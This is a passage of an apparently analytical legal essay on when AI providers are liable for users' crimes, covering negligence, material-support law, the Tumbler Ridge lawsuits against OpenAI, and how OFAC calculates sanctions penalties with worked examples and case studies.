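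*Cox* interprets copyright law, so it doesn't settle what happens when a user commits fraud or murder. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, who agreed only with the result, would have applied the ordinary law of aiding, which sometimes lets a court infer intent if a defendant knew that harm was substantially certain and went ahead. They excused Cox because a notice identified only an internet connection, and Cox couldn't tell which member of a household, or which neighbour with the password, had downloaded the songs. An AI provider would have more trouble with this argument, because most accounts belong to one person and the provider may have a record of exactly what that person asked.

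### Material support for terrorism

The criminal statutes on terrorism require knowledge, but they differ in what a defendant must know. Section 2339A of Title 18 makes it a crime to provide support knowing or intending that someone will use it for a listed terrorist crime. Section 2339B covers support to a foreign terrorist organisation that the State Department has designated. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew of the designation or knew that the organisation engaged in terrorism. They needn't prove that the defendant wanted to further any attack.

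The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), rejecting a challenge from people who wanted to teach a Kurdish militant group how to resolve disputes peacefully through international law. "Material support" includes services and expert advice, so access to a model very likely counts.

Suppose a front company for Hezbollah, which is both a designated terrorist organisation and on OFAC's list, uses a chatbot to do its payroll. If the provider doesn't know who the customer is, it has committed no crime under section 2339B, although OFAC can still impose a civil penalty. If a manager learns who the customer is and knowingly keeps the account open, that is a crime, even if the chatbot only does payroll. The victims of a Hezbollah bombing would still have difficulty winning damages, because *Taamneh* requires them to connect the provider's help to the attack.

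That connection needn't be very close, and suppliers have found it harder than social networks to show that it is missing. In *AstraZeneca v. Atchley*, victims of attacks in Iraq sued drug and medical-device companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2024), they allege that money and goods the companies gave to Iraq's health ministry financed the attackers. An appeals court allowed the claims before *Taamneh* was decided, and the Supreme Court later told it to reconsider. Paying a particular ministry is an affirmative act, so *Taamneh*'s reasoning about passive platforms applies less well.

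### Negligence and the criminal in between

A provider can be negligent without having known about the user. The victim has to prove that the provider owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable provider would, and that the breach caused the injury. Foreseeability matters to all three questions, because courts rarely expect anyone to guard against a danger that a reasonable person would not have anticipated.

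Duty is often the hardest part of a negligence claim to establish. People generally owe a duty of care when their own conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but they have no duty to control someone else or to warn others about that person. Special relationships can be exceptions. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, so someone a user defrauds may have a weaker claim against the developer than someone a user shoots.

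Whether the victim can establish a duty therefore depends heavily on how they describe the provider's mistake. A claim that the provider failed to call the police faults it for not controlling another person. A duty is easier to establish if the victim claims that the provider supplied a product that coached the user, because that claim concerns the provider's own conduct.

The victim must then show that the harm would not have happened without the breach. If a burglar asks a chatbot how to pick a lock, the provider can argue that he would have found the same advice in a video. This defence is stronger when the model repeats common knowledge than when it fixes the errors in someone's malicious code over a long exchange. It also gets stronger as open-weight models improve, because a user whom one company refuses can run one of those models at home.

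Even if the provider's mistake made a difference, the user chose to commit the crime, and courts used to treat that choice as breaking the chain of causation. Most American courts now ask whether the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If a landlord ignores a broken lock and a burglar walks in, the burglary doesn't excuse the landlord, because the risk of burglary made it careless to ignore the lock.

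The injury has to be foreseeable as well as the crime, though. In *Rankin's Garage & Sales v. J.J.* (2018), a garage had left a car unlocked with the keys inside. Two teenagers stole it and crashed, and one suffered a severe brain injury. The Supreme Court of Canada found that the garage owed him no duty of care. The garage could have foreseen a theft, but the evidence didn't show that it should have foreseen an injury to someone in the stolen car.

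AI companies may find it difficult to argue that they did not foresee misuse. The largest developers publish policies that name cyberattacks and biological weapons as risks of their models, and they build safeguards against those risks. A victim's lawyer will show the jury those policies as evidence that the developer knew of the risks.

### Hand's formula applied to a safeguard

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. His test requires a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss, or *B < PL*. Since precautions seldom remove a risk completely, *P* should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm.

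Suppose a provider bans users who describe plans for violence, but some return under new names. The provider could compare new accounts with banned ones by phone number, payment card and device. The figures here are invented. The check costs $400,000 a year. Without it, there is a 2% chance each year that a banned user returns and carries out an attack with the model's help, and the check reduces that chance to 1%. The attack would cause $60 million in losses.

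The check reduces the expected loss by 1% of $60 million, or $600,000, which is more than its $400,000 cost, so a provider that skips it is negligent. Suppose the provider could also verify the identity of all 50 million users at $1 each, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.5%. That would prevent $300,000 of expected loss at a cost of $50 million, so reasonable care doesn't require it.

The first result may not hold if the check also locks out innocent people. If it locks out 5,000 people who share a phone or a card with a banned user, and each loses $50 worth of use, the burden rises by $250,000, to $650,000, and the check is no longer worth having. A provider that counts only its own costs, or a court that looks only at the victim, will miss these losses and get the sum wrong.

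Even the careful provider leaves a 1% risk, which amounts to $600,000 a year in expected harm. The victims bear that loss under negligence, while the provider bears it under strict liability for damages.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before killing herself. She had been using ChatGPT, and OpenAI had noticed her before the killings.

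OpenAI has admitted that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's use was concerning enough for it to ban her account, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. She got round the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI first flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting, and did not alert the police.

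Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that victims, relatives and witnesses had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, by September. The newer complaints allege that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The province also sued on 21 September, partly to recover the cost of a new school. Its central allegation, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), is that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police, and Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this on whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. No court has yet decided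 whether it is true.

OpenAI has tried to end the cases in several ways. In September it argued that they belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that in November the company argued that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games. That argument may or may not protect what ChatGPT wrote, but it seems a poor answer to the complaint that OpenAI's staff read something alarming and told nobody.

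In response to that complaint, the company again asked for dismissal on 7 December, arguing that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The question of duty was therefore still open at that point. Days earlier, a federal judge had refused to keep all of Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions.

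The victims and families accuse OpenAI both of negligence and of aiding the shooter. The aiding claim looks weak after *Taamneh*, even though these plaintiffs, unlike Alassaf's family, allege that the attacker used the service to plan the attack. OpenAI had banned the shooter, so it is hard to argue that it joined her enterprise. The negligence claim is more promising because it doesn't require OpenAI to have intended harm. But the plaintiffs still have to show that OpenAI owed a duty and that a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting in February 2026.

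To apply Hand's formula, a court would have to consider the burden of a policy of calling the police, not just the very small burden of this one call, because OpenAI couldn't have known which of its worrying users would kill. If such a policy meant reporting 10,000 people a year, and all but a few were novelists, teenagers showing off or people in despair, the burden would include thousands of unnecessary police visits. The plaintiffs' best reply is that OpenAI's own staff had allegedly picked out this user as one to report.

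### Whether a knowledge rule rewards not looking

The most damaging evidence against OpenAI, the June 2025 flag, exists because OpenAI reviewed its users' conversations. A competitor that reviewed none would have no such record. If liability depends on knowledge, a firm can reduce its liability by learning less about its users, and the firms that learn least may be the ones whose users do the most harm.

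One reply is to count what a firm had reason to know (constructive knowledge), as trademark law does. Under *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. The third-country rule in *Epsilon* had similar wording, and Asra's website was enough evidence to satisfy it.

How useful a constructive knowledge standard is depends on how specific a company's reason to know must be. Copyright law has a safe harbour for companies that host other people's material, but they can lose it by ignoring facts that make infringement apparent. As Ochoa explains, courts have held that these facts must point to specific infringing activity, because the statute also says that hosts needn't monitor their services. A host that never looks may therefore never have a reason to know. Constructive knowledge works well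 against an AI company that ignores incriminating logs it has stored, but poorly against one that deletes its logs every night.

Wilful blindness has a similar limit. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company copied a French firm's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge of the patent. It held that the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning it, so recklessness and negligence are not enough.

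The manager who suspects the Dubai front and tells staff not to ask who owns it meets both conditions. A company that deletes conversations to protect its customers' privacy probably doesn't, even if it assumes that a few customers are criminals. It suspects no customer in particular, and protecting privacy is a respectable reason for deleting conversations.

A duty to monitor deals with the problem more directly by making failure to look a violation in itself. American banks must run anti-money-laundering programs and report suspicious transactions, and regulators can penalise a bank for an inadequate program without proving that it knew of any particular launderer. A legislature would have to create such a duty for AI companies, as some current bills would in various forms, and set a separate penalty for breaching it. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court said that even if the platforms had a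 duty to remove terrorists, breaching it would not have turned their inaction into aiding.

Under *Cox*, knowledge alone no longer makes an internet provider contributorily liable for its users' copyright infringement, so the provider gains little by staying ignorant. It can read every notice and do nothing. The two concurring justices warned that such firms now have no realistic prospect of secondary liability, whether or not they act on what they know.

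Ochoa nevertheless expects companies that host material to keep taking it down when copyright owners complain. They can still be liable for infringing copyright directly, or for profiting from infringement that they had the power to control, and neither kind of liability requires knowledge. Following the takedown procedure protects them from both. If he is right, a strict rule combined with a defence for firms that follow a set procedure will keep hosts diligent. This somewhat supports using strict liability in AI, although the copyright procedure is unusually simple because the copyright owner finds the infringement and tells the host where it is.

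So the objection is a serious one against rules that require actual knowledge, and constructive knowledge and wilful blindness answer only part of it. It has much less force against negligence, since a firm can be careless precisely because it didn't look. (Whether the threat of a penalty puts firms off auditing themselves is a separate question, and it arises under strict liability too.)

### Judging care that a court can't easily see

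A different weakness of negligence is that a court judging whether a provider was careful has to understand what its safeguards did, what alternatives were available and how well those would have worked. In the Hand example, the answer depended on whether a check reduced a yearly risk by one percentage point or half a point. Nobody can measure that precisely, and the provider has most of the relevant data.

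OpenAI's defence in the Tumbler Ridge cases relies on evidence that could also support the plaintiffs. The company says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and it accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively. A jury could take the refusals as proof that the safeguards worked, or as warnings about a user who still had an account. To choose between these readings, the jury would need to know how many other users trigger that many refusals and what became of them.

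Hindsight makes carelessness harder to judge. In an experiment Kamin and Rachlinski published in 1995, some participants had to decide whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about three quarters thought the risk too small to justify it. Others learned that a flood had happened, and most of them judged the city negligent for not taking the same precaution. Juries in AI cases will likewise consider one conversation that led to a disaster and hear much less about the millions of similar ones that did no harm.

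If courts deferred to what other AI companies do, the industry would set its own standard. Judge Hand refused to defer to industry custom in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but he held that custom can't be decisive because a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a precaution.

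Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose instead that courts examine how an AI system operates and treat its safety architecture as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. This would be better evidence than testimony about good intentions. It would help less with the Tumbler Ridge allegations, which mostly concern what the safety team recommended and who overruled it. Courts can judge the care taken in such decisions about as well for an AI company as for a hospital.

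Judges already use expert help to decide whether surgeons and aircraft designers were careful, and they make mistakes. AI safeguards are harder to judge in one respect, because they change every few months and a trial may take place years after the model has been retired. Under strict liability, a court can hold a provider liable without deciding whether it was careful. But someone may still have to judge the provider's care afterwards, as OFAC does when it sets a firm's penalty.

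## How OFAC sets penalties and what its cases show

OFAC would probably fine a company that knowingly served the Dubai front far more than a careful one that didn't know, although both would be liable. It still uses the penalty formula published in its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009), with updated amounts. In September 2026 OFAC moved its penalty procedures into a new part of its regulations, but the law firm Baker McKenzie says the new part records existing practice.

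### The base penalty

OFAC can take no action, send a warning letter, or issue a "Finding of Violation", which puts the violation on record without a fine. If it decides on a fine, it starts from a base penalty that depends on whether the case is egregious and whether the firm voluntarily disclosed the violation.

| | The firm disclosed it | The firm did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the transaction's value, up to $188,850 | An amount from a schedule, up to $377,700 |
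| Egregious | Half the statutory maximum | The statutory maximum |

These amounts are for each violation, and the statutory maximum is still the greater of $377,700 or twice the transaction's value. OFAC used the $377,700 figure when it settled with Extreme Networks in October 2026. Mr. Sanctions' *AI Corner* (2026) gives Extreme's base penalty as $1,699,650 for nine violations, or $188,850 each. That is half of $377,700, because OFAC judged the case egregious but Extreme had disclosed the violations.

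A few sanctions programs are based on other laws, which set different maximum penalties. The maximum for a violation of the Foreign Narcotics Kingpin Designation Act is $1,876,699, about five times the usual maximum. For the Trading with the Enemy Act, which covers the Cuba embargo, it is $111,308. So the most a provider can owe for one sanctioned customer it failed to notice depends partly on which law OFAC used to sanction that customer.

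The schedule in the top right box rounds the transaction's value up to the next step. The steps are $1,000, $10,000, $25,000, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000 and $377,700. A $20 payment therefore has a base penalty of $1,000, and a $60,000 contract has one of $100,000. (The 2009 schedule had a step at $170,000 and stopped at $250,000. OFAC revised it in *Amendment of Applicable Schedule Amount* (2022).)

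A disclosure counts as voluntary only if the firm tells OFAC before or at the same time as any government agency discovers the violation or a similar one. Answering a subpoena doesn't count. A firm also loses the discount if a bank blocked or rejected the payment and reported it to OFAC as the law requires, even if the firm's own report arrived first. An AI provider paid through banks could lose the discount this way without knowing about the bank's report.

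### Egregious cases and reductions

OFAC decides whether a case is egregious by weighing what it calls general factors. It gives the most weight to whether the firm acted wilfully or recklessly, and whether its managers knew or had reason to know about the conduct. It also gives substantial weight to the harm to the sanctions' aims and to the firm's circumstances, such as its size, its experience and the share of its business that the violations made up. OFAC's director or deputy director makes the decision.

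"Reason to know" includes what a firm would have learned through reasonable checks, so OFAC could in principle treat a merely negligent firm's case as egregious. In practice, it seems to reserve that category for conduct closer to recklessness, but the guidelines don't require this.

The remaining factors include the firm's compliance program, its efforts to fix the problem, its cooperation, how soon the violation followed a change in the rules, and the effect a penalty would have on other firms in the industry. OFAC can use any factor to raise or lower the base penalty, but the guidelines attach percentages to only two reductions. A firm that didn't disclose the violation but cooperated substantially generally gets 25% to 40% off. A firm with no penalty or Finding of Violation in the previous five years generally gets up to 25% off. The guidelines set no percentage for a good compliance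 program.

OFAC reduced Extreme's penalty by only 10%, to $1,529,685. Extreme had a clean record and had improved its controls, but OFAC treated its recklessness, its awareness of the conduct and the benefit to a company that makes missiles as aggravating factors.

### A thousand sanctioned subscribers

Suppose that 1,000 people under sanctions each pay an AI provider $20 a month for a year. The provider receives 12,000 payments, worth $240,000 in all. If OFAC treats each payment as one violation, the base penalty is one of these four amounts:

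| | The provider disclosed it | The provider did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $120,000 | $12 million |
| Egregious | about $2.27 billion | about $4.53 billion |

In the first box, half of each $20 payment is $10, and 12,000 times $10 is $120,000. In the second, the schedule counts each payment as $1,000. In the egregious boxes, the subscription price doesn't matter because the fixed sums of $188,850 and $377,700 are far larger.

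The subscribers and the revenue are the same in all four boxes. Calling the case egregious multiplies the base penalty by about 378 if the provider did not voluntarily disclose the violations, and by almost 19,000 if it did. So the size of the penalty depends largely on what the provider knew, even though it is liable either way.

This is much less true of large sales. If one sanctioned customer buys a $300,000 licence in a single payment, the base penalty ranges from $150,000 to $600,000. The base is lower for an egregious violation that the provider disclosed ($300,000) than for an ordinary one it didn't disclose ($377,700). The difference between knowing and not knowing is greatest for cheap services with many small payments, such as chatbot subscriptions.

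The Dubai front, which pays $2,000 a month for a year, is in between. If the provider didn't know, the base penalty for the 12 payments is $12,000 when it came forward and $120,000 when OFAC found out some other way. If the provider knew and said nothing, the base penalty is about $4.5 million.

The last three amounts in the table also depend on how OFAC counts violations. If it treated each subscriber's year as one violation, there would be 1,000 violations instead of 12,000, and those amounts would fall to a twelfth. The first would stay at $120,000 because it is half the total value, however OFAC divides it. If OFAC counted every conversation as a violation, the undisclosed amounts would be absurdly high, since the schedule sets a penalty of at least $1,000 for a transaction worth a few cents.

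All these figures are starting points. In the ordinary undisclosed case, a provider might get 25% off for a clean record and 40% off for full cooperation. If OFAC added the two reductions together, $12 million would become $4.2 million, still more than 17 times what the subscribers paid.

### Free accounts

The guidelines let OFAC estimate the value of a transaction if it can't otherwise work it out. It may use the market value of the service, the benefit to the sanctioned person or the benefit to the firm. Without such an estimate, a penalty set at half the price of a free account would be zero.

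For a chatbot, the market value could be the price of the cheapest paid plan, although a free plan usually offers less. The provider's benefit could be advertising revenue or the value of the user's conversations as training data. The user's benefit is the hardest to estimate and could be the largest, since a free chatbot's help in fixing a missile's guidance software may be worth far more than a $20 plan.

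The estimate matters most if the provider discloses the violation and OFAC doesn't call it egregious. If the provider doesn't disclose a non-egregious violation, the schedule sets a base penalty of $1,000 for any transaction worth less than that, including one worth nothing. Under that schedule, a provider with 1,000 sanctioned users on free accounts could face a base penalty of $1 million if OFAC counted each account as one transaction.

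How OFAC would count violations is less clear when there are no payments. It could treat each account, month or session as a separate violation. The case of Exodus, a company that gives away its software, offers some guidance.

### What OFAC called egregious at Exodus

Exodus Movement makes a free cryptocurrency wallet. Between 2017 and 2019 its support staff helped users in Iran, and in December 2025 the company agreed to pay $3,103,360 for 254 apparent violations. OFAC counted instances of customer support rather than downloads of the wallet.

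OFAC classed 12 of the violations as egregious and the other 242 as ordinary. In the egregious ones, Exodus's staff had suggested that users in Iran use a virtual private network to get around blocks imposed by exchanges that worked with Exodus. Because Exodus hadn't disclosed any of the violations voluntarily, the calculation starts from $377,700 for each egregious violation and $1,000 for each ordinary one. The total is $4,774,400, and a 35% reduction gives the $3,103,360 that Exodus paid.

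Twelve conversations accounted for about 95% of the base penalty. If OFAC had treated all 254 violations as ordinary, the base penalty would have been $254,000.

The case is a close parallel for AI providers, because the harmful advice was a few sentences of text. If a provider's chatbot told a user in Tehran how to hide their location from the provider, the company's staff might not know. OFAC would have to decide whether to treat the chatbot's answer like an employee's. Its focus on what managers knew would favour the provider, but under the guidelines it also considers whether the firm ignored warning signs.

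### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon's 2020 settlement fell in the lowest penalty category. Between 2011 and 2018, Amazon sold goods and services to people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, and to some people on OFAC's lists. Its automated screening missed an address in "Yalta, Krimea" because it recognised neither the city nor the spelling. It also missed orders for Iranian embassies and several hundred orders from listed people who had spelled their names correctly.

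The sales came to about $269,000, mostly in small retail orders. Amazon had disclosed them and OFAC didn't consider the case egregious, so Amazon paid half their value, $134,523. The statutory maximum was about $1.04 billion, more than 7,000 times what Amazon paid. An AI provider whose location checks fail in the same way could reasonably hope for similar treatment if it disclosed the failure.

Microsoft paid OFAC about $2.98 million in 2023 for 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019. It had sold software and services worth about $12.1 million to sanctioned companies in Russia and to people in Crimea, Cuba, Iran and Syria. Many of the sales went through resellers, and Microsoft often didn't know who the final customer was. Its screening also missed some names written in Cyrillic and some subsidiaries of sanctioned companies.

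Some employees of Microsoft's Russian subsidiary appear to have evaded the screening on purpose. OFAC still classified the case as non-egregious. It found no evidence that Microsoft's managers in the United States had known, and the company had investigated and disclosed the problem. Microsoft paid half of a base penalty of about $6 million.

Like Microsoft, Extreme Networks had a Russian subsidiary whose staff hid the real customer, and it disclosed the violations. But OFAC called Extreme's conduct reckless and the case egregious. Extreme paid about $170,000 per violation, while Microsoft paid about $2,200. The difference may be justified because Extreme's customer made missiles and had its address on the orders. Even so, the comparison suggests that a firm with rogue staff abroad can't predict its penalty from the formula alone, because the hardest part to predict is which row of the table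 OFAC will use.

### Brokers and banks

Online brokers may be the closest financial equivalent of AI providers, because they too serve customers they never meet. One such broker, TradeStation, had disclosed its 481 violations, and OFAC judged them non-egregious, according to KPMG (2026). TradeStation paid about $2,300 per violation.

Interactive Brokers, a larger firm, settled 12,367 apparent violations for about $11.8 million in July 2025, or less than $1,000 per violation. JD Supra's *OFAC Enforcement Spotlight* notes that the maximum penalty could have exceeded $5 billion. That case was also non-egregious, and the firm had disclosed the violations and cooperated extensively.

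A firm that doesn't report its own violations usually pays more. IMG Academy, the Florida school that enrolled students from families tied to a drug cartel, hadn't disclosed its 89 violations, which OFAC judged non-egregious, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). It paid about $19,000 per violation. But boarding school tuition is much higher than a typical online payment, so disclosure explains only part of the difference.

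Bank of America's case shows how automation can cause violations. In May 2021 the bank began using software to choose intermediary banks from a vendor's directory for cross-border payments. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the directory still included banks that OFAC had blocked. This was one of four problems behind 475 apparent violations, for which the bank paid $11,662,930, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 13, 2026* (2026). An AI agent that chose suppliers from an outdated directory could make the same mistake.

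### Binance and GVA Capital

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, paid OFAC $968,618,825 in 2023. The exchange had matched American users with users in Iran, Syria, North Korea and other sanctioned places in 1,667,153 trades, worth about $706 million. According to Paulsen and colleagues, OFAC judged the case egregious, gave Binance no credit for disclosure and alleged that it knew about the sanctioned users.

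If OFAC had applied the formula literally, the base penalty would have been nearly $600 billion, which Binance couldn't have paid. Binance settled for $581 per violation, much less per violation than Microsoft or TradeStation paid. OFAC clearly didn't reach that figure by taking an ordinary percentage off the base. A large AI provider that knowingly served many sanctioned users would probably be in the same position. The multi-billion-dollar amounts in the subscription example give OFAC a strong bargaining position, but they are not predictions of what the provider would pay.

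Knowledge still made a large difference to how much companies paid relative to the value of the transactions. Binance's total payment was larger than the value of the trades, while Amazon paid half the value of its sales and Microsoft about a quarter.

GVA Capital's knowledge is clearer because the San Francisco venture capital firm dealt with one sanctioned man. It invested $20 million for Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire, before OFAC listed him in April 2018. GVA knew the money was his and kept managing the investment after that, dealing with his nephew.

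In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA $215,988,868, the statutory maximum. Of this, $214 million was for dealings with Kerimov's investment, which had grown in value, and about $2 million was for failing for 28 months to fully answer a subpoena. Because the maximum rises with the value of large transactions, a company can face a penalty this large over a single valuable customer.

OFAC can also impose a large penalty for small dealings when the company knew about the sanctions. Gracetown, a property manager, continued dealings that benefited Oleg Deripaska, another listed Russian billionaire, after OFAC had told it about the sanctions. OFAC fined it $7.1 million in 2025. Mondaq reports that the transactions were relatively small and that OFAC allowed no reduction even though Gracetown had no previous record. A provider might be treated similarly if it received a letter from OFAC naming one of its subscribers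 and left the account open.

### Enforcement totals since 2019

OFAC publishes its settlements and penalties, and the yearly totals vary enormously:

| Year | Public penalties and settlements | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 26 | $1,289 million |
| 2020 | 16 | $24 million |
| 2021 | 20 | $21 million |
| 2022 | 16 | $43 million |
| 2023 | 17 | $1,541 million |
| 2024 | 12 | $49 million |
| 2025 | 14 | $266 million |
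| 2026, to October | at least 10 | at least $297 million |

In each year with a large penalty total, one or two cases account for most of the money. The banks Standard Chartered and UniCredit paid about 97% of the total in 2019, and Binance and British American Tobacco paid about 96% in 2023. GVA's penalty was about 81% of the total in 2025, according to Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*. In 2026 Adani Enterprises, an Indian company, agreed to pay $275 million over violations of the Iran sanctions, as ABA Banking Journal reported in June.

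Most of the other amounts are modest. The median of nine 2026 payments is $1.5 million, which Extreme paid. The payments range from Pegasus's $175,015 to Adani's $275 million. They include a $1 million penalty against FTI Consulting, which Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026) lists among June's main developments.

Individuals can pay as much as companies. In February 2026 an American who had been an executive and board member of four Syrian real estate companies settled 20 apparent violations for $3,777,000, according to OFAC (2026). That is exactly half the statutory maximum for 20 violations. In September a US resident who had co-founded an Iranian software company in 1987 and advised it agreed to pay $1,427,230 for 39 apparent violations, according to Mr. Sanctions' *September 10, 2026* (2026).

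OFAC says in each case whether the firm disclosed the violation and whether the case was egregious, but its yearly totals don't give the share in each category. Most cases are non-egregious, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Burning Question* (2026), a post written by Anthropic's Claude. But the Binance, British American Tobacco and GVA cases were all egregious and undisclosed, so that category accounts for at least 96% of the total penalty amount in 2023 and 81% in 2025.

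OFAC's penalty totals are weak evidence of how severe strict liability is. In the billion-dollar years, the totals mostly reflect penalties on firms that OFAC said had acted knowingly, and a fault-based rule would have covered those firms too.

### Whether the penalties deter violations

A penalty deters a firm that cares only about money if its size multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds what the firm gains by taking the risk. The provider with 1,000 sanctioned subscribers earns $240,000 from them. If it knows about them and does nothing, it risks a base penalty of $4.53 billion, so the expected penalty would exceed those earnings at any chance of paying above about one in 19,000.

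A provider that doesn't know whether it has sanctioned subscribers has to decide how much to spend on finding out. Suppose better screening would cost $500,000 a year and remove 900 of the 1,000 subscribers, losing the firm the $216,000 those 900 bring in. The total cost would be $716,000, and the penalty for an ordinary, undisclosed case would fall by $10.8 million, from $12 million to $1.2 million. The screening would pay for itself only if the chance of a penalty was above about 6.6% ($716,000 divided by $10.8 million). The firm might still buy it at a lower chance, because OFAC could call a firm with no screening reckless.

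Nobody knows the real chance that OFAC detects a violation, because there is no count of the violations it never hears about. It learns of others from firms that disclose them, banks that report blocked payments, other agencies and its own investigations. Insiders may become a bigger source, because the Treasury's financial crimes agency proposed rules in April 2026 that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what the government collects in cases above $1 million, according to Holland & Knight's *Sanctions 2026*.

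Research on ordinary crime, reviewed by the criminologist Daniel Nagin in 2013, suggests that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Companies may behave differently, because they employ people to calculate such risks and a very large fine can bankrupt them. But if the finding applies to them even partly, OFAC's maximum penalties deter less than their size implies.

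The ten-year limitation period makes a penalty more likely because OFAC has longer to find the violation. Firms must also keep the relevant records for ten years instead of five, according to Willkie's *OFAC amends Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025), so more evidence survives. But a penalty many years later may not worry the managers who made the decision, since they may have left by then. Exodus settled almost seven years after its last violation, so a chatbot provider's lack of a penalty so far is weak evidence that it has complied.

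The published cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because OFAC chooses which violations to pursue and its priorities change. Holland & Knight reports that OFAC has recently concentrated on "gatekeepers", such as investment advisers and lawyers, and that more than half of its 2025 actions concerned Russia. Penalties against an industry may therefore rise because OFAC has started looking at it, even if its firms are violating sanctions no more often than before.

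OFAC does not publicize most cases that end without a penalty. In 2009 it estimated that about 125 firms and individuals would disclose violations each year. Since 2019 it has announced between 12 and 26 penalties and settlements a year, many of which involved no voluntary disclosure. If disclosures still arrive at near the rate OFAC estimated, most of them end in a letter or nothing.

Careful firms are probably common among those cases. Nearly every published settlement describes something the firm should have done better, even if only recognising another spelling of Crimea. Pegasus had told its staff to compare customers' and suppliers' details with the sanctions list, but OFAC found serious gaps in its screening. The record therefore shows a good deal about how OFAC punishes careless and knowing violations, but very little about how it treats a firm that did everything right. Strict liability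 differs from negligence only for such firms, so the penalties are poor evidence of what strict liability adds to deterrence.

Settlements also leave OFAC's account of the facts largely untested. A firm that settles avoids a formal finding that it broke the law. Few firms go to court, but those that do sometimes gain from it. Epsilon settled for $1.5 million in 2018, after the D.C. Circuit sent back a penalty of about $4 million. In 2019 a federal court in Texas threw out a $2 million penalty against ExxonMobil. The company had signed contracts with the Russian oil company Rosneft, whose president, Igor Sechin, signed for Rosneft while personally under sanctions. The court held that OFAC hadn't given Exxon fair notice that this was forbidden.

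Another test is whether firms comply better after paying a penalty. Bank of America paid OFAC about $16.6 million in 2014, and its 2026 settlement covered 475 payments over three and a half years, beginning in 2021. The 2014 penalty didn't prevent these violations, but they are a tiny fraction of the payments such a bank handles in that time, and there might have been more without the first penalty.

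The yearly totals don't show whether firms have become more careful either. The number of public actions fell from 26 in 2019 to 12 in 2024, which may reflect greater care, but OFAC may also have become less active or moved its staff to bigger cases. In a 2020 article, *Going Fishing versus Hunting Whales*, Bryan Early and Keith Preble found that OFAC had already made a similar shift, from fining many small violators to pursuing fewer, larger ones.

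To measure deterrence, a researcher would need to compare similar firms under different rules. One possible comparison is between British banks and similar banks in France or Germany, because Britain switched to strict civil liability and the EU did not. If British banks then improved their screening more, the strict rule might be the reason. But Britain made the switch in the months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when both it and the EU were adding many Russian names to their sanctions lists and banks everywhere had reason to screen more carefully. It would be hard to separate the new rule's effect from the war's.

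## Whether compliance credit leads firms to look for violations

OFAC relies heavily on firms to find their own violations, because a sanctioned subscriber to a chatbot is very hard to detect from outside the company. But a firm that searches its records creates evidence against itself. Governments offer compliance credit (a lower penalty for a compliance program, self-disclosure, cooperation or repair) partly to make the search worth the risk. OFAC's credit is large enough to do that for some violations, but probably not for all.

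### How an audit can raise a firm's penalties

Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that strict liability can punish a firm for monitoring its employees. Employees who expect audits commit fewer violations, which lowers the penalties the firm expects to pay. But audits also expose violations that employees commit anyway. The authority may then learn of these through a subpoena, a report or a disgruntled colleague, so the firm pays penalties for more of the violations that occur.

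Suppose a firm commits 100 violations a year, and the authority learns of 10% of them and fines the firm $1,000 for each. The firm expects to pay $10,000. An audit would cut the violations to 70 but raise the share the authority learns of to 50%, so the firm would expect to pay for 35 violations, or $35,000. The audit would prevent 30 violations but raise the firm's expected penalties by $25,000, in addition to the cost of the audit itself.

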